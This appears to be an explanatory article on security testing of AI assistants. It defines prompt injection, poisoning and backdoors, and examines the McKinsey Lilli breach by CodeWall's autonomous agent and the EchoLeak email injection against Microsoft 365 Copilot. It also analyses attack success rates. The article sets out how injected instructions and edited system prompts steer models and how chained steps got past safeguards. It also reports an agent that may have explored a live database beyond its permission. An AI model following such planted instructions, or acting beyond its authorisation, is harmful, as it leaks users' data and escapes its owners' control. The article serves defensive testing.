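# Testing AI software for security: what hacking and shutdown have done, and what tests can show

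## The parts of an AI system and how a security test works

AI software is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies use it to answer customers, search their own files, write code and drive cars. Outsiders can break into such software and read the data it holds, feed it false data, or use it for purposes the owner forbids. A fault or an attack can also put it out of service.

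A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. A breach occurs when someone gains access to data or functions without permission. Security testing means looking for vulnerabilities, with the owner's consent, before a breach happens. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, compares one common form of testing to a doctor's health check, which detects high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. The comparison leaves out attackers, who deliberately try to cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

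### One request through a company's assistant

Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks the company's AI assistant how much parental leave she has and whether it can send the form to her manager. Her request passes through eight parts of the system, and many different people supply them.

She types into a web interface, a page that the company's developers wrote or that came with a product the company bought. The page holds little beyond the conversation on the screen, but it displays whatever the model returns, including links and formatting, so harmful output can reach her browser. To open the page, she must log in. The login system checks her credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system) and tells the other parts who she is. Many companies rent the login system from a specialist firm.

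The next part is the application code, which users never see. It gathers the text the model needs, sends it to the model and handles the reply. The company's programmers write some of this code, usually on top of free libraries maintained by people outside the company. The code also adds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words. In this example, the instructions might be to answer staff questions, keep replies short and not discuss other people's pay. The company's developers write the system prompt and keep it in a file or a database.

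The code then searches the document store for passages about parental leave. The store holds handbooks, contracts and emails, cut into short passages and indexed. These documents come from employees, customers, job applicants and sometimes the public web. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the code retrieves passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

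All of this goes to the model as one long text. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which an AI developer set by training the model on text from the internet and elsewhere. Most companies don't train their own model. They either send text to the developer's servers and get text back, or download a model with published weights and run it themselves.

The reply may be an answer or a request to use a tool. A tool is a function, such as checking a calendar or sending an email, that the application code runs when the model requests it. Tools come from the company, software vendors and plug-in writers. They often hold their own credentials because, for example, a mail server has to verify the sender. The tool's result is added to the model's input, the model produces another reply, and the loop continues until the form has gone to the manager. An AI system that uses tools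 in this way to carry out tasks is called an agent.

The company, or the firm that hosts its servers, keeps logs of the whole exchange. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the NCSC, David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Logs this complete also hold a second copy of any confidential information that users typed.

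The insurer, then, controls only part of its assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A weakness in one popular model can affect many different products, so Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, begin an assessment with an inventory of every part, including its version and origin, which they call an AI bill of materials.

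### What there is to protect, and from what

Security engineers usually sort harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it, and the insurer loses it if an intruder copies employees' chats. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended. Someone breaks it by editing the system prompt so that the assistant gives the wrong leave entitlement, which could go unnoticed for months because the answers still look fine. Availability is the share of time a system works for the people entitled to use it. It falls when the assistant stops responding, whether because a server has failed or because an attacker has overloaded the system, which is called a denial of service.

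Vassilev and colleagues use much the same scheme but add a further aim for attacks on generative AI. They call it misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output. For example, someone might get dangerous instructions from a public chatbot without stealing the operator's data or stopping its service. Most operators would still want a test to find that weakness.

Prompt injection is a common kind of attack that uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text in directly or hide it in a document, email or web page that the model will read later, which is called *indirect* prompt injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV.

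Data poisoning means placing false or malicious items in the data that a model learns from or looks things up in. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, while *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, also covers the poisoning of document stores.

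A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model itself. Researchers have made backdoors that persisted through later safety training, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can easily miss them.

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software, data or services they obtain from others. For the insurer, that could mean a tampered library in the application code or a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor.

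### A test from permission to retest

The procedure for looking for such weaknesses is older than language models. Most of NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* also applies to AI.

A security test starts with written permission, because testing without permission is a break-in. NIST calls for a written plan that states who the testers are, which systems they may touch, how they will treat sensitive data and what happens if something goes wrong. The plan also lists systems that are off limits, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If testers will do things that company policy normally forbids, a document called the rules of engagement authorises those actions. If part of the system is on someone else's network, its owner usually has to consent in writing as well.

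Testing an AI assistant nearly always involves systems that belong to someone else. Cloud hosts set standing rules for such tests. Microsoft's rules apply both to customers testing the systems they rent and to the testers they hire, and Microsoft may interrupt any attack in progress, even if it is a valid test. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft forbids all denial-of-service testing and sends customers to approved simulation partners instead. Testers who find a way into Microsoft's own systems must stop once they have shown that it works.

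Next comes the threat model, an account of who might attack, with what access and for what purpose. Vassilev and colleagues separate four kinds of access. At the insurer they might look like this:

| Access | Who might have it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sending questions to the model | Any employee with a login | Direct prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt |
| Changing material the model reads | Anyone who can email a claim or upload a CV | Indirect prompt injection |
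| Changing training data | The owner of a website that the model's developer copies | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Changing the model itself | An insider, or the publisher of a downloaded model | Backdoors, removal of the model's refusals |

Purpose matters because it decides where testers look. An employee curious about salaries and a criminal after customers' bank details may have identical logins.

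Testers then probe the system. In NIST's scheme, they gather information, attack, and use what the attack reveals to look again. They repeat these steps because they are mostly looking for combinations of small weaknesses that together give more access than any of them would alone. For AI systems, OWASP also recommends testing the parts separately. To check the document store, testers query the index directly with different users' credentials. If a junior employee's account retrieves passages from the board minutes, the store has failed, even if the model does not repeat them. To check the tools, testers bypass the model and send forbidden requests straight to the access controls, because a rule that exists only in the system prompt gives no protection against injection. They also check whether an agent under attack can alter or suppress its own logs.

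Harguess and Ward note that penetration testers usually work on a replica to avoid corrupting the live model or exposing users' data. OWASP asks that the replica have the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the real system. An assistant tested with an empty document store or a disconnected mail tool would look much safer than it is.

Testers keep a log throughout the test. NIST recommends recording the time of each test, the tool, the commands and the address of the testing machine. The log helps when testers are blamed for an unrelated failure, and it helps defenders tell a test from an attack. If testers find an actual intruder, NIST advises them to report it immediately and stop work on the affected systems.

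Testers report serious findings to the owner at once and put the others in a final report, with a risk rating and a suggested remedy for each. OWASP wants the report to list what nobody tested, and treats those gaps as findings too. This seems right, because a reader who sees only a list of flaws can't tell a sound component from an untested one.

The system's owner repairs the flaws that the testers find. NIST urges owners to look for the causes behind individual flaws, since one unpatched server often means that the company has no working routine for patches. The testers then repeat the attack to check the repair, and the whole cycle later starts again. The UK Health Security Agency, in *Penetration testing*, requires its teams to test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant change to the architecture.

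### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Security testing can mean very different amounts of work. An automated scan compares a system with a database of known weaknesses. It checks for many weaknesses quickly but raises many false alarms, and at best it shows that a weakness may be present. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. The testers exploit a weakness to prove that it is real and to see how much access it gives them. In red teaming, people or programs act as an adversary. A full red team engagement has a goal, such as obtaining customer records, and allows any technique a real attacker might use, within legal and ethical limits.

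Red teams often work without the knowledge of the staff on duty. According to NIST, these covert tests give a better picture of everyday security because staff behave as they normally would. But NIST also says they are slow and costly, and miss many vulnerabilities because the testers take the easiest way in and try not to attract attention.

In AI, "red teaming" has also become a looser term. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a structured effort to find flaws, including undesirable behaviour by the model. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses it for any third-party safety and security evaluation. A company that has "red-teamed" its chatbot may have paid people to provoke offensive answers without having anyone test the login.

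Tests also differ in how much information the testers are given. In a black-box test they know roughly what an outsider would know, while in a white-box test they receive source code, configuration details and often user accounts. The security firm NCC Group observes that everyone agreed in theory to assume a knowledgeable attacker, yet most penetration tests were black box, probably because this seemed more realistic. That is a weak reason, because attackers can take as long as they like to learn a system, while a black-box tester on a fixed schedule will spend much of the time rediscovering what the owner could have provided at the start.

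The terms "white box" and "black box" have a narrower sense for models, where a white-box attacker is one who knows the weights. A company that rents its model can't show testers the weights, so its test may be white box for the code but black box for the model.

### Why a model needs tests of its own

Most of this also applies to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. A language model differs mainly in that it takes instructions and data through the same channel.

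Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how engineers fixed this by sending commands on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing in advance which part is the command, so nothing the user types can count as one.

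David C argues that models have no equivalent boundary between instructions and data. The system prompt, the employee's question and the applicant's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give priority to its real instructions. Both measures make injection harder, but neither creates a boundary. Filters that block known phrases do little, since an attacker can always reword. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

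A tester can confirm that a database query is parameterised, but one who tries two hundred injections against an assistant and fails learns only that those two hundred failed. It is therefore worth spending part of the test on what an attacker could do after a successful injection. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online discussion: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an assistant should have no access to payroll while it is reading a stranger's email. Testers can check these permissions much more reliably than they can check the model's judgement, because ordinary code enforces them.

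The other difficulty is that the same input can give different outputs. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the application commonly picks among them at random, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated unchanged. OWASP therefore tells testers to run each attack several times and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. It needs careful interpretation, as the case of Microsoft 365 Copilot will show. The length of the conversation also matters, because an attack that fails in a single exchange may succeed by the tenth.

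Spring and Bawa think people exaggerate such differences. They argue that ordinary software can also be unpredictable, and cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce. They think AI testing should be part of ordinary software testing, with some adaptation.

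They have a point about randomness, but their argument doesn't apply to the shared channel. A programmer who finds a race condition can correct the code, but no one has found the line to correct in a model that follows instructions from a CV. Their practical conclusion still fits the insurer's assistant well, because only one of its eight parts is a model. The login, the application code, the database and the tools can all have the flaws that such software has always had. For example, someone who gets into the database where the company keeps its system prompt can rewrite the assistant's instructions without prompt injection.

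## McKinsey's Lilli: an old database flaw that reached the AI's instructions

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built for its staff. Consultants use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. It went live in 2023 and by early 2026 was handling more than 500,000 prompts a month. In February 2026 an outside program found a way into the database behind it, where McKinsey also kept Lilli's system prompts.

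The program was an AI agent built to carry out penetration tests without a person directing each step. It belonged to CodeWall, a London security start-up whose founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee. Most of the public detail comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. McKinsey has confirmed that it fixed a vulnerability, but has not confirmed CodeWall's figures.

### From the first finding to publication

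CodeWall says the agent itself proposed McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public policy on reporting security flaws and recent updates to Lilli. But Price told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that had such policies and met a few other criteria.

On 28 February the agent started with McKinsey's domain name and no login. It found public documentation for Lilli's API, the interface other programs use to send Lilli requests. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one job, such as running a search or returning a user's past chats. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those had a flaw that gave access to the live database. According to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the whole database within two hours. Price said the model use cost $20.

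CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's security chief asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the text before publication and agreed to the date.

### Why scanners missed the flaw

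The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a user's input runs as a command in SQL, the language most databases use. Lilli's developers had used the standard defence, a parameterised query.

But they had protected only half of each request. An API request usually consists of field names, each paired with a value. On a search page, the field might be "department" and the value "tax". CodeWall says Lilli's code handled the values safely but copied the field names straight into the SQL command. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries don't protect field names. The usual remedy is to accept only names from a fixed list.

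This mistake is easy to make because the company's own web page normally supplies the field names, and a programmer may forget that a stranger can send different ones. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who reviewed the claims in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, notes that most testing tools and methods concentrate on values rather than field names. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, found nothing when CodeWall ran it against Lilli. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent, and it worked out the rest from further messages over fifteen attempts.

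Price also says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. That may be true, but he doesn't say whether the testers were asked to test this endpoint. If they weren't, the scope of the test was more at fault than their methods.

The agent then combined the injection with a second flaw. Lilli returned records without checking whether the requester was allowed to see them, so the agent could read individual employees' search histories and see what they were working on.

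### What was within reach and what anyone took

CodeWall's figures are very large, and several of them need qualifying.

| CodeWall's figure | What it counts | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million | Chat messages in plain text | CodeWall does not say how many the agent read |
| 728,000 | Files | Probably file names only |
| 57,000 | User accounts | More than McKinsey's whole staff |
| 3.68 million | Passages in the document store | CodeWall does not say how many the agent read |
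| 95 | Model configurations | Often reported as 95 system prompts |

The Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, cites a person close to McKinsey who said the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall replies, in effect, that the file names alone were sensitive, and adds that the entries included download addresses. There were also more accounts than McKinsey's roughly 40,000 staff, or the 45,000 users that McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* gives for the firm-wide launch. The extra accounts may belong to people who have left.

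*Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, reports that the agent gained access to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall itself reports 95 *configurations* across 12 types of model, and says separately that the system prompts were in the database the agent could write to. It is therefore uncertain how many prompts an intruder could have rewritten, although even one would be serious.

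Kiledjian mainly objects that CodeWall doesn't distinguish between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall's post has no screenshots or other proof, and its figures may be row counts. A query can return a count of 46.5 million rows without returning the rows themselves. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour figure, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw and its scope, and it doesn't claim to have copied the messages in bulk.

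McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) says the firm fixed the flaw within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else without permission. Both this and CodeWall's account can be true if the agent mostly counted rows. But the statement covers only client information and doesn't mention employees' search histories, which CodeWall says its agent read, or whether anyone had changed a prompt in the previous two years.

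CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound as bad as possible. Its post ends by inviting companies to become customers. In October 2026 the company formally launched with $4 million in funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* presents the McKinsey case as a demonstration of the product. Later coverage adds little independent evidence. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1412*, lists one report, CodeWall's post. McKinsey's confirmation and quick repair are the best evidence that the flaw was real and serious, but the evidence for the figures is much weaker.

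### Changing the advice without changing the code

The number of stolen messages may understate how much write access to an AI assistant matters. Lilli's system prompts set how it answered questions, cited sources and decided what to refuse. Anyone who could edit them could change its advice to every consultant who used it.

Suppose an intruder adds an instruction to play down a certain kind of debt when assessing companies. Hundreds of consultants asking about hundreds of different companies would then get fluent answers that cite real McKinsey documents but all play down that debt. At 500,000 prompts a month, a change that applied to every request and lasted a week would affect more than 100,000 answers, some of which would end up in advice to clients.

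CodeWall also says that an altered prompt could make Lilli put confidential details into text that consultants paste into client documents, or could remove the rules that stop it from disclosing internal data. An intruder with write access to the document store could do something similar by altering the passages that the model receives as evidence.

Prompt injection, by comparison, usually has to overcome a model's training to put the operator's instructions first. Someone who edits the system prompt doesn't face that obstacle, because the model treats the edited text as the operator's instructions. The better the model follows its operator, the more reliably it follows the intruder's text. Testing how well Lilli resists hostile questions would therefore not detect this weakness.

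Such a change can also bypass the review by colleagues and the automated tests that code changes normally go through before release. CodeWall also says that an altered prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian calls that claim too absolute, because databases can record every change if their owners turn that feature on.

CodeWall does not claim to have changed any of Lilli's prompts, but tampering with an AI system's instructions has happened outside a test at least once. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package called Haiou, found by the security company Check Point. The package is offered as a way to remove the restrictions on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but it also alters the agent's trusted instructions so that it keeps advertising another company's service. Advertising is a fairly harmless use of this method and easy to notice,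 but slanted financial advice would be much harder to spot.

### Was this an AI vulnerability?

Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that it was not one "at its core". Open documentation, missing logins and SQL injection are old failures that in this case happened to lead to an AI system. Kiledjian and D'Angelo largely agree. D'Angelo doesn't blame the model, although he had some incentive to because his company sells tools for testing AI models.

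The Lilli story prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx, three testers at the German firm Security Research Labs, to examine another large organisation's assistant. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, they report that a debugging feature, left on by mistake, displayed the administrator's password to anyone who triggered an error. The password let them read every conversation and change the assistant's settings. They also found live login tokens that gave access to a directory of millions of employee accounts. None of this involved manipulating the model. Wharton describes an even simpler failure at Sears Home Services, where a researcher found 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases with no password.

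The objection is therefore right about the cause, and a company that spends its whole testing budget on hostile prompts will miss flaws like these. Rehme and colleagues think this happens often, because hurried managers focus on the model and neglect the servers around it.

It is less convincing about the consequences. Someone who edits a bank's table of interest rates also changes what every customer gets without touching the code, but a program can reject a rate that is out of range. A system prompt is free text, and no simple rule separates a harmful sentence from a useful one. The effects of a changed prompt are also harder to notice because they are spread across thousands of answers that would have differed anyway. Rai himself thinks the writable prompts were the neglected part of the story, and says that traditional security frameworks have no category for that risk.

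The label matters most after a breach. A team that treats the event as an ordinary database leak will ask what data the intruder saw. Wharton recommends also asking whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether staff need to recheck answers already given.

### Tests that would have revealed the weakness

The easiest test requires no knowledge of SQL. A tester sends a harmless request to every endpoint without logging in and checks that each request is refused. A few endpoints, such as the login page, have to be open, so the owner writes down these exceptions first. A script could test 200 endpoints in minutes, and it should have found the 22 that didn't require a login. The list of endpoints must come from the code as well as the documentation, since developers often leave old endpoints undocumented.

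Even with a login requirement, any employee could have used the injection. Finding it requires reading the code for places where a field name goes into a database command, or using a tool that tests field names as well as values. Automated checks can help set priorities. Datadog's *Unauthenticated route with SQL injection vulnerability* describes one that looks for endpoints that require no login and run a query that users can influence. To test for the second flaw, access to other employees' search histories, the tester logs in as one employee and requests another's history.

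Other tests assume that an intruder has already got in. The vulnerable endpoint recorded searches, so its database account didn't need permission to change system prompts. A tester can log in to a replica with that account and try to edit a prompt. The attempt fails if the prompts are stored separately under separate credentials. This is probably the most useful test, because it works even if nobody finds the injection flaw.

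The owner also needs to know when a prompt has changed. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts, and a way to undo unauthorised changes. For an integrity check, the company can compute a short fingerprint of each approved prompt and compare it with the fingerprint of the prompt in use. It has to store the fingerprints and the change log separately from the prompts, or an intruder with write access could alter them too. The company can test all this by changing one harmless word in a prompt on the replica, without telling anyone, and measuring how long it takes someone to notice.

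### AI agents as penetration testers

CodeWall concludes instead that companies need agents like its own. In March 2026 it used the same agent against two of McKinsey's rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran database queries for anyone, without a login, and had permission to change the data. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the agent took 18 minutes to find a working password in a file that Bain's website sent to every visitor, then reached 9,989 AI conversations and a readable system prompt. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* reports that Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scope, and that BCG said the flaw affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data.

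CodeWall argues that a yearly test can't keep up with software that changes every week. That seems right, and a $20 test can run far more often than one that takes people two weeks. But CodeWall's posts don't show that agents find more than skilled people do. They describe successes, don't say how often the agent found nothing, and report no test that gave an agent and a human team the same task. CodeWall admits that any scanner could have flagged the password at Bain, and Rehme and colleagues took over an assistant without using an AI agent.

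The evidence that AI makes such work cheaper and easier is stronger, and some of it comes from outside CodeWall. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to help it get into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw within six hours in a WordPress plug-in used by more than 40,000 websites. Intruders benefit too. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work.

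An agent that tests other people's systems also needs permission and a point at which to stop. Price told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit authorisation. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems, and that such a policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a live database. MCC, a US government aid agency, for example, tells testers to stop and report as soon as they come across non-public data. Under that rule, CodeWall's agent would have had to stop when the first real employee identifier appeared, before it had counted the messages or opened anyone's search history.

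## Microsoft 365 Copilot: hidden instructions in an email, and how resistance to them is measured

Lilli was hacked through a mistake in ordinary code. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, was vulnerable because it searches its users' email, and anyone can send them an email. In January 2025 researchers at the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an email could make Copilot disclose the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

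### From the inbox to the attacker

Like the insurer's assistant, Copilot retrieves passages for its model. It takes them from an employee's mail, documents and chats, so some may come from strangers.

The attack had three stages, in which Copilot took in untrusted text, read private data and sent data out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. The attacker's email looked harmless but contained instructions for the model. When Copilot's search later picked up that email, the model received it together with the employee's own material and followed the instructions to pick out something confidential. The answer then carried that information to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the combination of these three stages the "lethal trifecta" and says researchers had already shown similar attacks on a dozen other products.

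Those earlier attacks usually worked only if the user clicked a link. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that the first steps of Aim's attack also needed a click, and that a further step removed that need. Microsoft had defences, including a classifier (a program that sorts text) to catch injected instructions. Each step of the attack got past a different safeguard, so someone who tested the safeguards one at a time might well have approved them all.

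GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, holds the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and NIST rated it 7.5 (high). News reports mostly give only Microsoft's score. Both organizations assumed an attack that is simple to carry out, requires no login or user action, and exposes highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

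Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), so customers had nothing to install. The fix took about four months, while McKinsey closed Lilli's open endpoints in a day. Switching off an endpoint is much easier than stopping an assistant from reading email, which is one of its functions.

Nobody seems to have been harmed. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's assurance that no attacker accessed sensitive user data, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use. CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the flaw became public, and GCVE still showed that entry in November 2026. Outsiders can't easily check this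 because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the logs. An attack would still have been valuable to criminals. Field Effect lists chat histories, documents and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, among the data an attacker could have reached, and CISA judged that attackers could automate the method.

Finding the complete attack took skill, but a simpler test could have revealed its last stage. The tester assumes that the injection has already worked and puts a made-up secret in a test account. Acting as an ordinary user, she asks Copilot to include the secret in various kinds of answers, and monitors the network to see whether the secret leaves. If it does, the owner has a flaw to fix, however well the model resists hostile emails.

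### How researchers measure resistance

To measure the first stage, researchers build simulated tasks. They might ask an agent to summarise a folder of invoices, one of which contains an instruction to forward the folder to an outside address. The agent has a working mail tool in a closed environment, and a program checks whether the agent sent the email. Researchers repeat this with many tasks and planted instructions to calculate an attack success rate.

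The best-known tests of this kind come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The planted instructions are meant to cause data theft, data destruction, system takeover or unauthorised payments.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an assistant that refused to open any email would score zero. Researchers therefore also measure task success, the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes with its defences on. Suppose an assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks, and 10 of 100 attacks on it succeed. A new filter cuts the successful attacks to 2, but it also blocks so many harmless messages that the assistant completes only 60 tasks. Some owners would accept that, but many would switch the filter off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report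 released with that model, describes training meant to strengthen resistance while preserving legitimate work. Its section on prompt injection gives attack figures but no task success rate.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether attempts or environments are counted. VentureBeat describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. If 13 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, for example, the rate per attempt would be 1%. The rate per environment would be 10% if each success came in a different environment, but under 2% if all 13 came in just two. A company that sees only the 1% figure can't tell whether its assistant is slightly vulnerable in many environments or highly vulnerable in a few.

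### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each try succeeds with a probability of 2% and the tries are independent, the chance that one try fails is 0.98 and the chance that 100 all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. At least one try therefore succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

In practice, repeated attack attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the success rate rose from 4.7% for a single strong attack to 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The difference is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but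 keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries.

Applying the simple formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate how often repetition alone succeeds. But the formula doesn't account for learning, and an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next email accordingly may do better than it predicts. The average also understates the risk to an owner whose assistant is one of the weak cases.

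Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If testers try 300 attacks and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

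This calculation also assumes independent tries, and it covers only attacks like those in the test.

### Figures from the second half of 2026

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gave way within 15 attempts to 8.5% of 1,810 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, compared with 27.0% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. As a browser agent, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 scenarios.

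| Model | Test | How attempts count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Each query separately | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Each query separately | 2.87% |

The first two rows may not be a fair ranking, because each developer published its own result and Gray Swan's collection of attacks changes over time. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, and safeguards can change a result a lot. VentureBeat reports that when the older Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a screen with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

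Astra's own two figures, 8.5% and 0.21%, are also far apart, partly because the first allows 15 attempts and the second counts each query separately. But 15 independent tries at 0.21% would give only about a 3% chance of at least one success, so the attacks themselves must matter too. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses it in the internal test, so a model may well learn to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses. Gray Swan's attacks come from outside OpenAI, which makes 8.5% the more informative figure for a buyer.

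GPT-6 Sol, a related model, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Astra resisted 99.79%. The two percentages look close, but nearly 14 times as many attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol. Both models resisted 99.99% of *direct* attacks, which users type in themselves. An earlier model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). EchoLeak was an indirect attack, so the indirect figure is the relevant one for a company protecting an email assistant.

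Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5.5, came out on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) makes the weaker claim that its results were similar or better on every injection test Anthropic reports. When working as an agent without its extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Injection tests measure whether a stranger can take over the assistant, while refusal tests measure whether it will help a user who means harm, so a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

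Smaller models are also getting better at ignoring hidden instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. This matters because companies often use cheap models to sort large amounts of incoming mail, which can include text from strangers.

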